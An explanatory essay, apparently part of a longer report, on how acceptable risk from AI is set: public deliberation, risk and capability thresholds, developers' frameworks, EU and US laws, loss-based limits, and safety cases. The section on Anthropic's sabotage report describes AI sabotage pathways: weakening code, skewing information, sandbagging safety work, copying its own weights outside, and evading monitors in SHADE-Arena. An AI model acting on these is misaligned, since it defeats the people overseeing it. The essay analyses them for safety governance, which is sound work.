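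How an organisation runs the process seems to matter a great deal. *Practice*, another chapter of the National Research Council's 2008 review, reports that success is more likely when the full range of affected people take part and help to formulate the problem. In a study of the government's clean-up of nuclear sites, the two local boards that had standing committees and met for two days every other month scored highly on every measure. Two boards with neither long meetings nor standing committees scored at or near the bottom. The comparison covers only eight sites, and more committed communities may simply have created more active boards.

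### Cost, delay and capture

Deliberation takes time and money. The Florida power company described below spent more than 18 months working with outside advisers to choose a site. The 1996 committee argued that leaving affected people out can cost more. Opponents who cannot question the purpose of an assessment often attack its technical details instead, and officials then pay for years of extra studies.

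That reply is plausible for disputes like Yucca Mountain, where the government had already spent billions without convincing the public. It is weaker as a general claim about saving money, because the committee had no figures comparing the full cost of decisions made with and without deliberation, and Langbein's later finding on lawsuits is evidence against one of the expected savings. The better defence is that most decisions need little or no extra deliberation, so an organisation can reserve its effort for the few that need more.

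People without technical training may also slow down a discussion or misunderstand it. The National Research Council committee accepted this and proposed teaching them, or finding experts they trust to speak for them. The groups that most need this help can least afford it. A trade association can send a toxicologist to every meeting, while a farm worker may lose a day's pay by attending one. The committee therefore wanted organisers to pay for travel and technical advice where necessary.

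The better-funded side can also steer a process to suit its own interests. For example, a company that profits from the present rules can delay changes to them by repeatedly asking for more analysis. The committee suggested that participants agree beforehand on how they will finish. They could set a deadline, decide by majority vote, or let any two members together block a proposal. Such rules make stalling harder, but a member can still walk out, as the rural water suppliers' representative did.

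Agencies may also stall, or listen politely and ignore what they hear. The committee called this "illusory deliberation" and thought it could leave people more resentful. It also advised organisers to say at the start what the law or the budget prevents them from changing, so that nobody spends months on a proposal the organisers could never accept.

Participants in a deliberation may not be representative of the people at risk. Open meetings attract people with time and strong opinions, while an organiser who picks the participants can leave out critics. Renn's method partly addresses this by giving different roles to interest groups, which know what might go wrong, and randomly chosen citizens, who have no organisation to defend. A small random panel can still miss a minority that faces most of the danger, so organisers may need to invite members of that minority directly.

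Even a careful process can fail if politicians reject it. In 1992 California began ranking its environmental problems by risk. Scientists did the ranking separately from the people who considered law, economics and policy. Participants objected that the rankings would still contain policy judgements and might overlook how unequally the risks fell on different communities. The state added a committee on environmental justice and let the groups work together. The final report counted harms such as the loss of "peace of mind" alongside disease. Trade organisations complained to the press and the governor that it played down science in favour of people's values and fears. It was an election year, and the state released the report but apparently never used the rankings.

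The committee considered making the results of some deliberations legally binding, which would have prevented this, but it did not work out the advantages and drawbacks. An obvious drawback is that voters cannot remove a panel of volunteers as they can a governor.

### Could AI developers do this?

In most of these cases a public agency was in charge. The Florida Power Corporation's search for a power station site, which began in the late 1980s, is a closer parallel for AI because a company ran it. The company asked a group of its own managers and staff to decide what made a good site and how much each consideration should count. It put the same questions to eight outsiders, including academics, officials, an environmental lawyer and members of environmental and business groups. Each group gave the considerations weights that added up to roughly 100. The company's group then saw the outsiders'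 weights and reasons and revised its own. These are some of the results:

| Consideration | Company at first | Outsiders | Company afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to wetlands | 54 | 15 | 14 |
| Closeness to land already damaged | Not used | 19 | 11 |
| Surface water quality | 11 | 15 | 19 |
| Effect on county taxes | 3 | 10 | 11 |
| Closeness to towns | 6 | 0 | 11 |

The company had guessed badly at what the outsiders would care about. It gave more than half of the total weight to wetlands, while they spread their concern more widely. They also raised a concern the company had missed, that a remote site would protect people from the plant but might bring roads and houses to unspoilt country, so they preferred land that was already damaged. The company eventually chose such a site, and two of the outsiders, who might have been expected to oppose it, publicly supported how the company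 had made the choice.

An AI developer could do the same with the choices in its assessment. The team in the invented example counted all deaths equally and left out fraud and lost jobs. Outsiders could set their own weights for these harms, and the team could report how the result changed. The advisers in the Florida exercise, however, only helped to decide where the company should build, not whether it should. A panel that can only adjust a developer's list of harms has a similarly limited role if the developer has already decided to release the model.

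Not every release would need its own panel. New models resemble earlier ones in many ways but can affect a very large number of people, so releasing one is close to what the committee called repeated decisions with wide impact, such as permits for power plants. It recommended standard procedures for these decisions, with room for more deliberation in unusual cases. A developer could involve affected people when it writes its safety framework, and again when a model can do something dangerous that earlier ones could not.

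Affected people could also improve the estimates. The invented team assumed that a successful attack on hospital computers would kill 1,000 people. Nurses and hospital technicians would know how long their wards could work with paper records. If they convinced the team that 200 deaths was more realistic, the expected deaths from that attack would fall from ten a year to two. They might also point out that several hospitals share one supplier, which would raise the figure.

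The company can share its assumptions without revealing its attack methods, so secrecy need not prevent any of this. But the panel would need someone it trusts to confirm that the tests took place and gave the results the company reports.

The people affected by a general-purpose model are harder to find than the neighbours of an incinerator, who live in one area and can send representatives to a meeting. The model may harm people in many countries, including some who have never used it, and no organisation represents them all. A random sample of Americans would leave out most of them. Renn's division of labour would help here too. Hospitals, banks and trade unions in several countries would name the harms, and randomly chosen citizens would then weigh them.

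At least one exercise has tried to consult people about AI in this way. In 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, worked with OpenAI to ask which risks from AI to evaluate. That question belongs to the early steps of the committee's process, where people formulate the problem and choose the outcomes. The 2008 reviewers thought this stage especially important, and FAS's *Public Participation in Environmental Decisionmaking* quotes their view that "the power to define the questions to be addressed" is critical.

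But if the public only helped list the risks, the developer would still make the later choices, such as how much testing to do and what limit to set on deaths.

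## Who decides how much risk from AI is acceptable?

The invented company's board chose its own limit of 25 deaths a year. An American aircraft maker cannot choose its own limit for catastrophic failures, which are those that would stop a plane from flying on and landing safely. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets that limit at one in a billion per hour of flight.

### Limits in older industries

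Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, reviewed risk limits in several industries to see what AI companies and regulators could learn from them. The British nuclear regulator uses two limits. It treats the risk from a power station as unacceptable if a member of the public has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of dying from it, and as broadly acceptable if the chance is below 1 in a million. Between those limits, the usual rule is that the operator must keep reducing the risk until doing so would cost grossly more than it is worth. Engineers call this keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable". Critics find the rule vague and think it can stifle innovation, but it gives operators a reason to reduce risk below the upper limit.

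The US Food and Drug Administration decides whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for the patients who would take it, rather than applying a single number of this kind to all medicines. It may therefore accept side effects in a cancer drug that it would not accept in a headache pill. In all three industries, a public authority makes the final decision about acceptable risk.

Regulators have set their risk limits in several ways. Some looked at the risks that people already accept in everyday activities such as driving. American nuclear regulators compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor. Most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries, which may be why so many use one in a million per year as the limit for an individual's risk of death. Very few have weighed costs and benefits systematically. Shipping regulators did so by working out how much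 benefit aviation produces for each death, measured by company revenue, and applying the same ratio to ships. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, since a scientific discovery can be worth far more to society than to the company whose model helped to make it.

Regulators agree much less about accidents that kill many people at once. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, a British authority accepts a yearly chance of 1 in a million in the transport of dangerous substances. The Swiss environment office accepts only 1 in 100 billion for fixed installations and tunnels, which is 100,000 times stricter. Limits for different activities need not match, but a regulator for AI could hardly find the right limit in another industry's rules.

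A limit can also protect some people more than others. American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. American nuclear regulators consider the risk to individuals within one mile of a plant separately from the risk to the population within 50 miles, so they know roughly who they are protecting.

People can use or misuse an AI model almost anywhere, so the people at risk are not confined to one area. Those who decide how much risk to accept are therefore seldom the most exposed. If criminals use a company's model to attack a hospital abroad, patients there may die, while the company keeps the revenue from its sales. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set limits on such risks. But a national regulator would only partly solve the problem, because it does not answer to patients in other countries either.

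### From a limit on harm to a limit on ability

A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, such as an average of 25 deaths a year. A capability threshold is a level of a model's ability at which its developer must add safeguards or stop. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, because they can test what a model can do more reliably than they can estimate how many deaths it might cause.

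Some laws also use compute thresholds, which are based on the amount of calculation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for instance, has extra requirements for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Training compute is easy to measure but is a poor guide to danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models for closer examination.

One recommendation is for companies to use a risk threshold to help set a capability threshold. A company first chooses the risk threshold. It then builds a risk model, which maps the steps by which an AI system's abilities could lead to harm. Finally, it looks for the level of ability at which the estimated harm would exceed the risk threshold.

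Suppose the invented company's board allows hospital attacks to account for 15 of its 25 deaths a year. The team still expects ten groups to try an attack each year, gives each a 10% chance of getting past the safeguards, and assumes that a successful attack kills 1,000 people. If *s* is the chance that a group succeeds once it is past the safeguards, the expected number of deaths a year is:

10 × 0.1 × *s* × 1,000 = 1,000*s*

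This stays within the limit as long as *s* is no more than 1.5%. If experts judged that a model able to complete more than 40 of the team's 100 hacking tasks would push *s* above 1.5%, the capability threshold would be 40 tasks. If better safeguards let only 1% of groups through, the expected deaths would fall to 100*s*. The company could then accept *s* as high as 15%, and so release a much more capable model.

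The weakest part of this derivation is the link between the test score and *s*, which depends on the experts' judgement. The threshold can also go out of date even if the model doesn't change. If twenty groups a year tried an attack instead of ten, the highest acceptable value of *s* would fall to 0.75%, and a threshold of 40 tasks would be too high.

Koessler and colleagues found that companies setting capability thresholds in 2024 seemed to consider mainly whether an ability could cause a catastrophe, not how likely it was to cause one. This can make a threshold stricter than necessary, for example if very few criminals have the laboratory skills to use the model's advice. It also hides the value judgement, since nobody has stated what probability of catastrophe would be low enough to accept.

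### The case for and against a number

A numerical risk threshold lets a company treat different dangers consistently. Without one, it might withhold a model expected to cause five deaths a year through cyberattacks but release one expected to cause fifty through biological weapons, without noticing the inconsistency. A threshold also links the risk estimate to a decision, so managers cannot commission an estimate and then ignore a worrying result. And it commits the company to a limit before anyone has seen the estimate.

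A limit on risk also appeals to regulators because it does not prescribe particular safeguards, so companies can look for cheaper or better ones as the technology changes. But the regulator then has to check each company's risk estimates, which takes a lot of expertise.

The most serious objection is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. Aviation has a milder form of this problem. A plane would have to fly for about 114,000 years to complete a billion hours, so engineers calculate the chance of a catastrophic failure instead of observing it. But they have long records of how often parts fail. AI companies have few past incidents to learn from and a poor understanding of why their systems fail. The information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might attack.

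Another objection is that general-purpose AI resembles electricity, which has countless effects that its suppliers cannot foresee and should not have to answer for. Koessler and colleagues reply that this is a reason to specify which effects count rather than to give up on thresholds. A regulator could, for example, count harm to users and harm by criminals but leave out job losses caused by AI. That would make the threshold workable, but excluding job losses is a value judgement. The period also matters, because a limit on harm within 12 months would suit a company's business cycle but could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

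Thresholds also give companies a reason to make low estimates. Suppose a regulator allowed the invented company's model to cause at most 15 deaths a year. The team's estimate is 20, with 10 from hospital attacks and 10 from an engineered disease. If the team assumed that criminals would do five times better than its testers instead of ten, the estimate for hospital attacks would fall to 5 and the total to 15, which is within the limit. The company could then release the model, and an outsider would struggle to prove that the lower assumption was wrong.

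Koessler and colleagues suggest using more assessors, including outsiders, or asking different people to estimate different stages of an attack. One person might estimate the chance that a terrorist obtains a pathogen, and another the chance that the terrorist then releases it. This makes it harder for anyone to bias the final estimate. Regulators could also make their own estimates. Capability thresholds would not remove the temptation to bias results, because a company can test a model half-heartedly and report that it lacks a dangerous ability.

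Setting a threshold for acceptable risk requires somebody to decide how much a life is worth, how much future generations matter and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. People may never agree on these questions, but companies already answer them implicitly whenever they release a model. Without a stated threshold, companies still make these judgements, and it is harder for others to see what they are.

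Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them until risk estimates improve. If an estimate exceeded the threshold, the company might have to tell its board or a regulator, or run more tests, but it would not automatically have to withhold the model. This is sensible while the estimates are so uncertain, but it leaves a company free to carry on after exceeding its own limit. The threshold's value as a safeguard therefore depends largely on whether the board or regulator can stop the company.

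#### False precision

Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical risk scores can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, particularly when people use them to compare very different dangers. Some harms, such as discrimination, are hard to express as a number. Others, such as losing control of an AI system, have no historical record from which to calculate a frequency.

This is a good objection to precise estimates, but a weaker one to precise limits. The hypothetical board's limit of 25 deaths is exact because the board chose it, whereas the estimate of 20 deaths is uncertain. The company could keep its limit and report its estimate as a range, say 5 to 60 deaths. It would then need a rule for ranges that include the limit, such as withholding the model unless the upper end is below 25. That rule would be another value judgement, but readers could see it.

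Developers usually decide whether each risk is acceptable separately and have no stated rule for the total. A company that allowed 15 deaths a year from each of four dangers could end up accepting 60. American regulators of rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 in a million for flying debris, toxic gas and blast. They replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is close to the sum. Setting a single limit for AI would be harder because its harms are so varied, and because it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should rule out a model whose other risks are tiny.

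Later proposals are meant to make thresholds more useful even without perfect estimates. Ziosi and colleagues cite work that links capability thresholds to numerical risk tiers and specific scenarios. They also cite work that would give the public a say in the acceptable level of risk through panels of people with different interests. Such panels would need the kind of public deliberation that the National Research Council committee described.

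### What developers have committed to

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI checked how far companies have gone in stating their limits. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, they scored twelve developers' safety frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% meant the framework did not mention the subject, and 100% meant it met the highest possible standard.

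The median company scored 18% overall, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 51%, so most companies could improve a great deal by adopting practices already in use.

The companies scored especially low on stating a risk tolerance, the most risk they are willing to accept. Meta scored highest with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. Almost all the others scored below 10%. None of the twelve stated a tolerance that combined the severity of a harm with its probability.

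xAI, for example, referred to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI called a harm severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or if the economic damage ran to hundreds of billions of dollars. A reader can tell from these definitions what the companies want to avoid. But the reader cannot tell whether they would release a model with a 1 in 100 chance of causing it, or only one with a chance of 1 in 100 million. Google DeepMind linked its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" and defined neither the risk nor the harm.

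Nearly every company also scored zero for seeking outside guidance on its risk tolerance. In the frameworks Stelling and colleagues examined, senior executives usually made the final decision. OpenAI made its leadership responsible for accepting any residual risk, though its board could reverse a decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" made the decision.

Companies can also change their thresholds. One version of Google DeepMind's framework set a threshold for models that could substantially speed up AI research, for example by doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress. The next version dropped that figure and compared progress only with "historical rates", which makes it harder for outsiders to tell when a model has reached the threshold.

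The scores have several weaknesses. They measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The criteria came from earlier work led by a member of the same team, and SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. Some of the scored documents are also out of date. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy the team had scored, dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, and published its reasons at length.

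Stelling and colleagues suggest that low scores on analysing risk may partly reflect a lack of mature methods. The best practices of all twelve companies combined would earn only 28% in that area, compared with 75% for governance. A lack of mature methods is a fair excuse for not knowing the probability of a disaster but a poor one for not stating a tolerance, because a company can state what probability it would accept before anyone can measure the real one.

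### Legal duties

A law can require a company to choose a level of acceptable risk, to justify that level, or to publish it. A company with only one of these duties could, for example, publish a level without justifying it, or justify one to a regulator without telling the public.

The EU puts most weight on choosing and justifying the criteria for acceptable risk. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in 2025. They must then give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the Code requires them to apply criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable and to include a safety margin. The margin must allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out its full abilities, and people who get around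 the safeguards. If the invented company adopted a margin of five deaths, it would have to treat its limit of 25 as 20, and its model would only just pass.

Signatories also have to write a report on each model that gives their reasons for going ahead. If the risk is unacceptable, they should add safeguards, halt the release or withdraw the model. The Code allows estimates in words, such as "moderate", as well as in numbers. The companies choose the acceptable level of risk themselves, but they have to explain the decision to an authority that can question it. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' frameworks often lacked the required margin.

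California's SB 53, a 2025 law, puts more weight on publication. Large developers have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models that only their own staff use. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It sets no numerical limit on how likely such an incident may be, so each company has to decide what likelihood is acceptable.

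A developer that violates its own framework can face a fine of up to $1 million, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. This gives companies a reason to be vague. If the invented company promised to withhold any model it expected to cause more than 25 deaths a year, releasing one with an estimate of 40 would clearly break that promise. A promise to keep risks "appropriately low" would be much harder to break. A duty to publish is therefore most useful when the law also specifies what the company must state.

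New York's legislature went further in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025. It would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which could have let a court overrule a company's view of what was acceptable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after agreeing changes that brought it closer to California's law, which emphasises published safety plans and incident reports. Neither state's law nor the EU's Code sets a maximum probability of disaster like the one the FAA sets for aircraft.

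### Limits that developers would share

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits among themselves. A company that holds back alone may lose business to a less careful one, a problem that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, described in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. In September OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to do safety and security work, without knowing whether its rivals had comparable standards.

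Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. These limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They also proposed that a developer should have to show it has sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. They want the first limit to depend on how well people can monitor the models.

They would measure capability partly by perplexity. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. As it reads a passage, the model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A perplexity of 2 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Developers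 usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions.

A limit on loss might be useful because it could make developers stop before they reach a dangerous ability that nobody has thought to test for, which an ordinary capability threshold cannot do. According to OpenAI figures reported in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The company saw transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity once loss fell below 0.8. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be.

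Loss has a serious gap as a measure, however. It describes a model after pretraining, the first stage of its training, in which it learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for doing tasks well. This can make it far more capable without improving its loss. Anthropic's chief science officer responded on 4 December, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures while arguing that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gave his figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on a general index of capability:

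| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also warned that developers could manipulate the measure, and that a limit on pretraining would lead them to use more reinforcement learning. Badly designed rewards can teach a model to score highly in ways its developers did not intend.

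Pachocki had already acknowledged some of these problems. Mint's *Explained* quotes his list, which includes that companies using different data are hard to compare and that loss doesn't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. He therefore proposed combining perplexity with other measurements.

In the LessWrong post *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much a limit on perplexity alone would slow progress. Among models whose weights anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as the best of them (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a limit would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was unsure that it would hold, particularly because companies under a limit would put more effort into other kinds of training.

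Kaplan would combine several measures. Developers would test finished models on general benchmarks, test directly whether they can evade monitoring, and track how much AI speeds up AI research. External auditors would work inside the companies, and developers would wait before using a new model internally to help build its successor. These measures cover more of the danger than loss does, but they would be harder to turn into a single limit that every company could check.

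Both proposals concern capability thresholds, and neither is based on a stated risk threshold. Suppose developers agreed to stop at a loss of 0.70 until they had better monitoring. They would still have to decide how good the monitoring must be, which depends on how large a chance of losing control of AI they would tolerate. Pachocki had set neither a first limit nor a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Altman and Brockman accept that applying the standards will involve "some degree of judgment", but do not say whose.

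They say "society must answer" how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but propose no procedure for doing so. On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for a law requiring risk assessments, independent testing and oversight, as Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reported. A law could give the decision to people voters can remove, but only if it also made somebody outside the companies responsible for setting the acceptable level of risk.

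## What do developers' safety cases say about their value judgements?

Developers mostly choose their own level of acceptable risk. Readers therefore need to see how a developer decided that its model met that level, and a safety case is the natural place to look. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and engineers now also use them for aircraft, cars and high-rise buildings.

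A safety case begins with a top claim about the whole system. Its writers divide that claim into sub-claims and support each one with evidence, together with an argument for why the evidence is good enough. The invented company's case might look like this:

- Top claim: the model is safe enough to release, because people who misuse it will kill no more than 25 people a year on average.
  - Sub-claim: attacks on hospital computers will cause no more than 10 of these deaths. The evidence is two weeks of tests. The argument is that criminals will get past the safeguards at most ten times as often as the testers did.
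  - Sub-claim: engineered diseases will cause no more than 10. The evidence is a set of estimates by experts.
  - Sub-claim: all other misuse will cause no more than 5. The evidence is that the team looked for other serious threats and found none.

The safety case contains value judgements at every level. The limit of 25 deaths defines "safe enough". The case covers only misuse, so deaths from bad medical advice do not count. The company treated two weeks of testing as enough, although longer tests would have given it more confidence. It was also willing to go ahead with a weak sub-claim about other misuse, despite the remaining doubt.

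In a safety case, the argument matters as much as the evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published template for giving no argument to connect its evidence to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. A record of failed hacking attempts does not show why criminals would fail too. To supply the missing argument, the template's writers would have had to state assumptions like the invented company's factor of ten.

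### Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, dated February 2026, has the structure of a safety case. Its top claim is that the model does not pose a significant risk of sabotage. Four main claims support it:

1. Models that Anthropic trains with its current methods are relatively unlikely to have dangerous goals that they pursue consistently.
2. The company's tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
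3. The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests.
4. The model is limited in how well it can reason without leaving a readable trace and in how well it can carry out long plans. These limits make it very difficult for the model to do ambitious harm under the company's monitoring and security.

Anthropic supports the claim about training with its experience of earlier models and its researchers' difficulty in producing a consistently misaligned model on purpose. It bases the claim about long plans partly on a survey of 16 staff, none of whom thought that better tools could turn the model into a replacement for a junior researcher within three months.

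Anthropic does not think any one of the first three claims is enough on its own. It accepts that the model might behave dangerously in rare situations that nobody tested, and relies on its safeguards to deal with those. It then examines eight pathways to catastrophe, such as the model hiding weaknesses in code for later models to exploit, or skewing the information that reaches a government. For each, it grades the factors that reduce the risk as strong, moderate or weak. It concludes that the overall risk is "very low but not negligible". METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, agreed with that rating but thought several sub-claims were weak without more analysis.

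The table shows how openly Anthropic made the value-laden choices in the main text.

| Choice | What the report contains | Stated, implied or left out |
|---|---|---|
| Which threats to cover | Harm caused largely by the model's own actions; deliberate misuse by people is excluded | Stated |
| Which settings to study most | Use inside Anthropic, where the company expects much of the risk to arise | Stated, with reasons |
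| What counts as a catastrophe | A reference to "mass-casualty events or similarly bad outcomes" | Implied |
| What to compare the risk with | A rating of both marginal and absolute risk | Stated |
| How much confidence is enough | "High but not perfect confidence" that the model has no consistent dangerous goals | Implied, because Anthropic treats this as sufficient without saying why |
| How to combine the graded factors | Separate grades, with no rule for adding them up | Left out |
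| Which doubts to leave open | A list of weaknesses in the safeguards, and of events that would undermine the case | Stated |
| How small "very low" is | No number or range | Left out |
| How much risk is acceptable | No limit | Left out |
| What to withhold from the public | Details that would help attackers, or whose commercial sensitivity outweighs the public benefit | Stated |

Anthropic is most open about its doubts. It says it made only a modest effort to check whether staff would report bad behaviour by the model, and that it never tested its automatic monitors from end to end. It also lists 13 assumptions behind the case, with an example of what would undermine each. One assumption is that many people can see what the model is doing. Anthropic would doubt this if it deployed a new model in a risky setting where fewer than 25 technical staff had any meaningful view of its behaviour.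 Readers can use this number to check whether the assumption still holds, but Anthropic does not explain why it chose 25.

Other thresholds are harder to use. Part of the evidence that the model could not hide dangerous goals comes from SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a harmful side task unnoticed while doing an ordinary job. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning. Anthropic says it has no firm basis for deciding what score should worry it, but later adds that a score above 60% from a new model clearly would.

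Suppose a catastrophe required three hidden steps, each as hard as the test and independent of the others. A model that succeeded at each step 18% of the time would complete all three about 0.6% of the time. At 40%, it would do so about 6% of the time, and at 60%, about 22%. The test cannot show which of these chances is too high.

Anthropic openly states a trade-off about the model possibly trying to copy its own weights to an outside server. The company thinks the reduction in risk from catching an attempt "arguably outweighs" the damage the model could do if it succeeded, presumably because a failed attempt would be a useful warning. That judgement depends on how likely each outcome is and how bad a success would be, and Anthropic gives no figures for either.

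It also applies "very low" both to the marginal risk from its own systems and to the absolute risk across the industry if every developer had similar models and practices. If ten developers each added a 0.01% chance of catastrophe, the total would be about 0.1%. Both figures might count as "very low", but the label would then cover a tenfold difference.

### How the case changed from the pilot

Anthropic developed this case from the pilot that Bowman and colleagues published in October 2025 as practice for possible future obligations under the company's policy. *Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, a LessWrong post, described the pilot as the first time a developer had made "something like a safety case" for a model.

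In the pilot, Anthropic's (2025) main claims about an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, were that it was unreliable at very complex tasks, could not reliably cover its tracks on them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. By February, Anthropic was assessing a more capable model and put the claims about goals first. It called its evidence that the new model could not work as an independent researcher "more tenuous than for any previous model".

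Across the pathways that appear in both reports, seven matching factors also received a lower grade in the February report, and none received a higher one. For example, in the pilot, Anthropic thought a model deliberately working badly would be unlikely to more than triple the time needed for a safety experiment, because people still did much of the work. It graded this limited dependence on AI as a moderate protection. In February it thought the delay could be up to fourfold and changed the grade to weak.

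The overall rating was still "very low". Better evidence about the model's goals might justify keeping that rating, since Anthropic had added a separate claim about training and tested the newer model in more realistic settings. But without a rule for combining the grades, a reader cannot tell how many more grades would have to fall before the overall rating changed.

The pilot also had a ninth pathway, in which the model leaked Anthropic's secrets onto the internet. Anthropic counted this as a route to catastrophe by "granting our assumption" that its effectiveness reduces the risk from AI overall. People who think the company makes AI more dangerous would reject that assumption, and the wording shows them where they disagree. Anthropic considered this pathway the least well controlled of the nine, but also the one that led least directly to catastrophe. The February report omits the pathway,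 and its chapter on pathways doesn't explain why.

### A standard for "safe enough"

In many older industries, the people who write a safety case do not choose the standard it has to meet. For example, the "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) rule, which requires operators to add a further safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, underpins British safety regulation well beyond nuclear power.

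Suppose the invented company could buy a filter that would prevent 2 of the 20 expected deaths a year for $30 million. If it values preventing a death at $10 million, the filter's benefit is $20 million. An ordinary cost-benefit comparison would let the company refuse the filter. Under ALARP it would probably have to buy it, because a cost of one and a half times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. If the filter cost $300 million, or 15 times the benefit, the company could reasonably refuse.

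To apply the rule, the company has to write down which safeguards it rejected, what it thinks a life is worth and how large a disproportion counts as gross. Readers can then dispute each choice.

If a model has even a tiny chance of ending humanity, and the harm counts as infinite, then probability multiplied by severity is infinite too. Feakins and colleagues suggest that ALARP eases this problem because it lets an operator stop adding safeguards at some point and go ahead. But if the harm were infinite, no safeguard that reduced the chance could cost too much, so the developer could never stop adding them. Somebody has to put a finite value on the catastrophe before ALARP can work.

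The main text of Anthropic's February report contains neither a numerical limit nor an ALARP test. Anthropic argues that its "relatively modest" safeguards will be enough to contain the risk of many of the pathways. Under ALARP, it would also have to show that stronger safeguards were not worth their cost. The pilot came a little closer to an ALARP argument because it had an appendix on feasible new safeguards. An ALARP argument would start from such a list and explain, for each safeguard, why the operator had not adopted it.

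Carmakers follow an international standard that sets safety levels for different parts of a vehicle, with stricter requirements where a failure would be worse. No outside body has given AI developers an equivalent standard, so Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote their own safety levels. The example that Feakins and colleagues offer also leaves the standard open, because its top claim, that an AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", has no probability attached.

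### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft refuelled in the air during a mission over Afghanistan. Eleven minutes later the crew received a fire warning. Within minutes the aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably escaped during the refuelling and ignited on an exposed part of a duct.

The Nimrod had a safety case, finished the year before. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the official review's figures, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

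*Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of that inquiry, concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire hazard and prevented the disaster. But the people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and the work became an exercise in filling in forms. They also missed a warning in 2004, when the same kind of duct ruptured on another Nimrod.

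Haddon-Cave found similar problems in many of the Ministry of Defence's other safety cases. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, a summary by an aviation safety consultancy, lists twelve of them. Some writers set out to give the answer the ministry wanted. Some were outside consultants who might never have seen the aircraft. Auditors tended to check how a safety case was produced rather than whether its conclusions were right. The ministry was also under pressure to save money, and a former senior officer told the review that by 2004 promotion depended on being "on top of your budget".

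The assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" hid a value judgement about how hard to look for hazards, which people made before they had considered how much harm a mistake could do. Stating a limit on risk would not have helped much, because an assessor who has missed a hazard will find the risk to be within almost any limit.

Anthropic uses a related kind of evidence, but more carefully, when it argues that people have used earlier Claude models widely without seeing signs of consistent dangerous goals. It warns that the same argument could not show that all its future models will be safe, and it names events that would make it reconsider. The Nimrod safety case should have included such events, so that the ruptured duct would have been a reason to reopen it.

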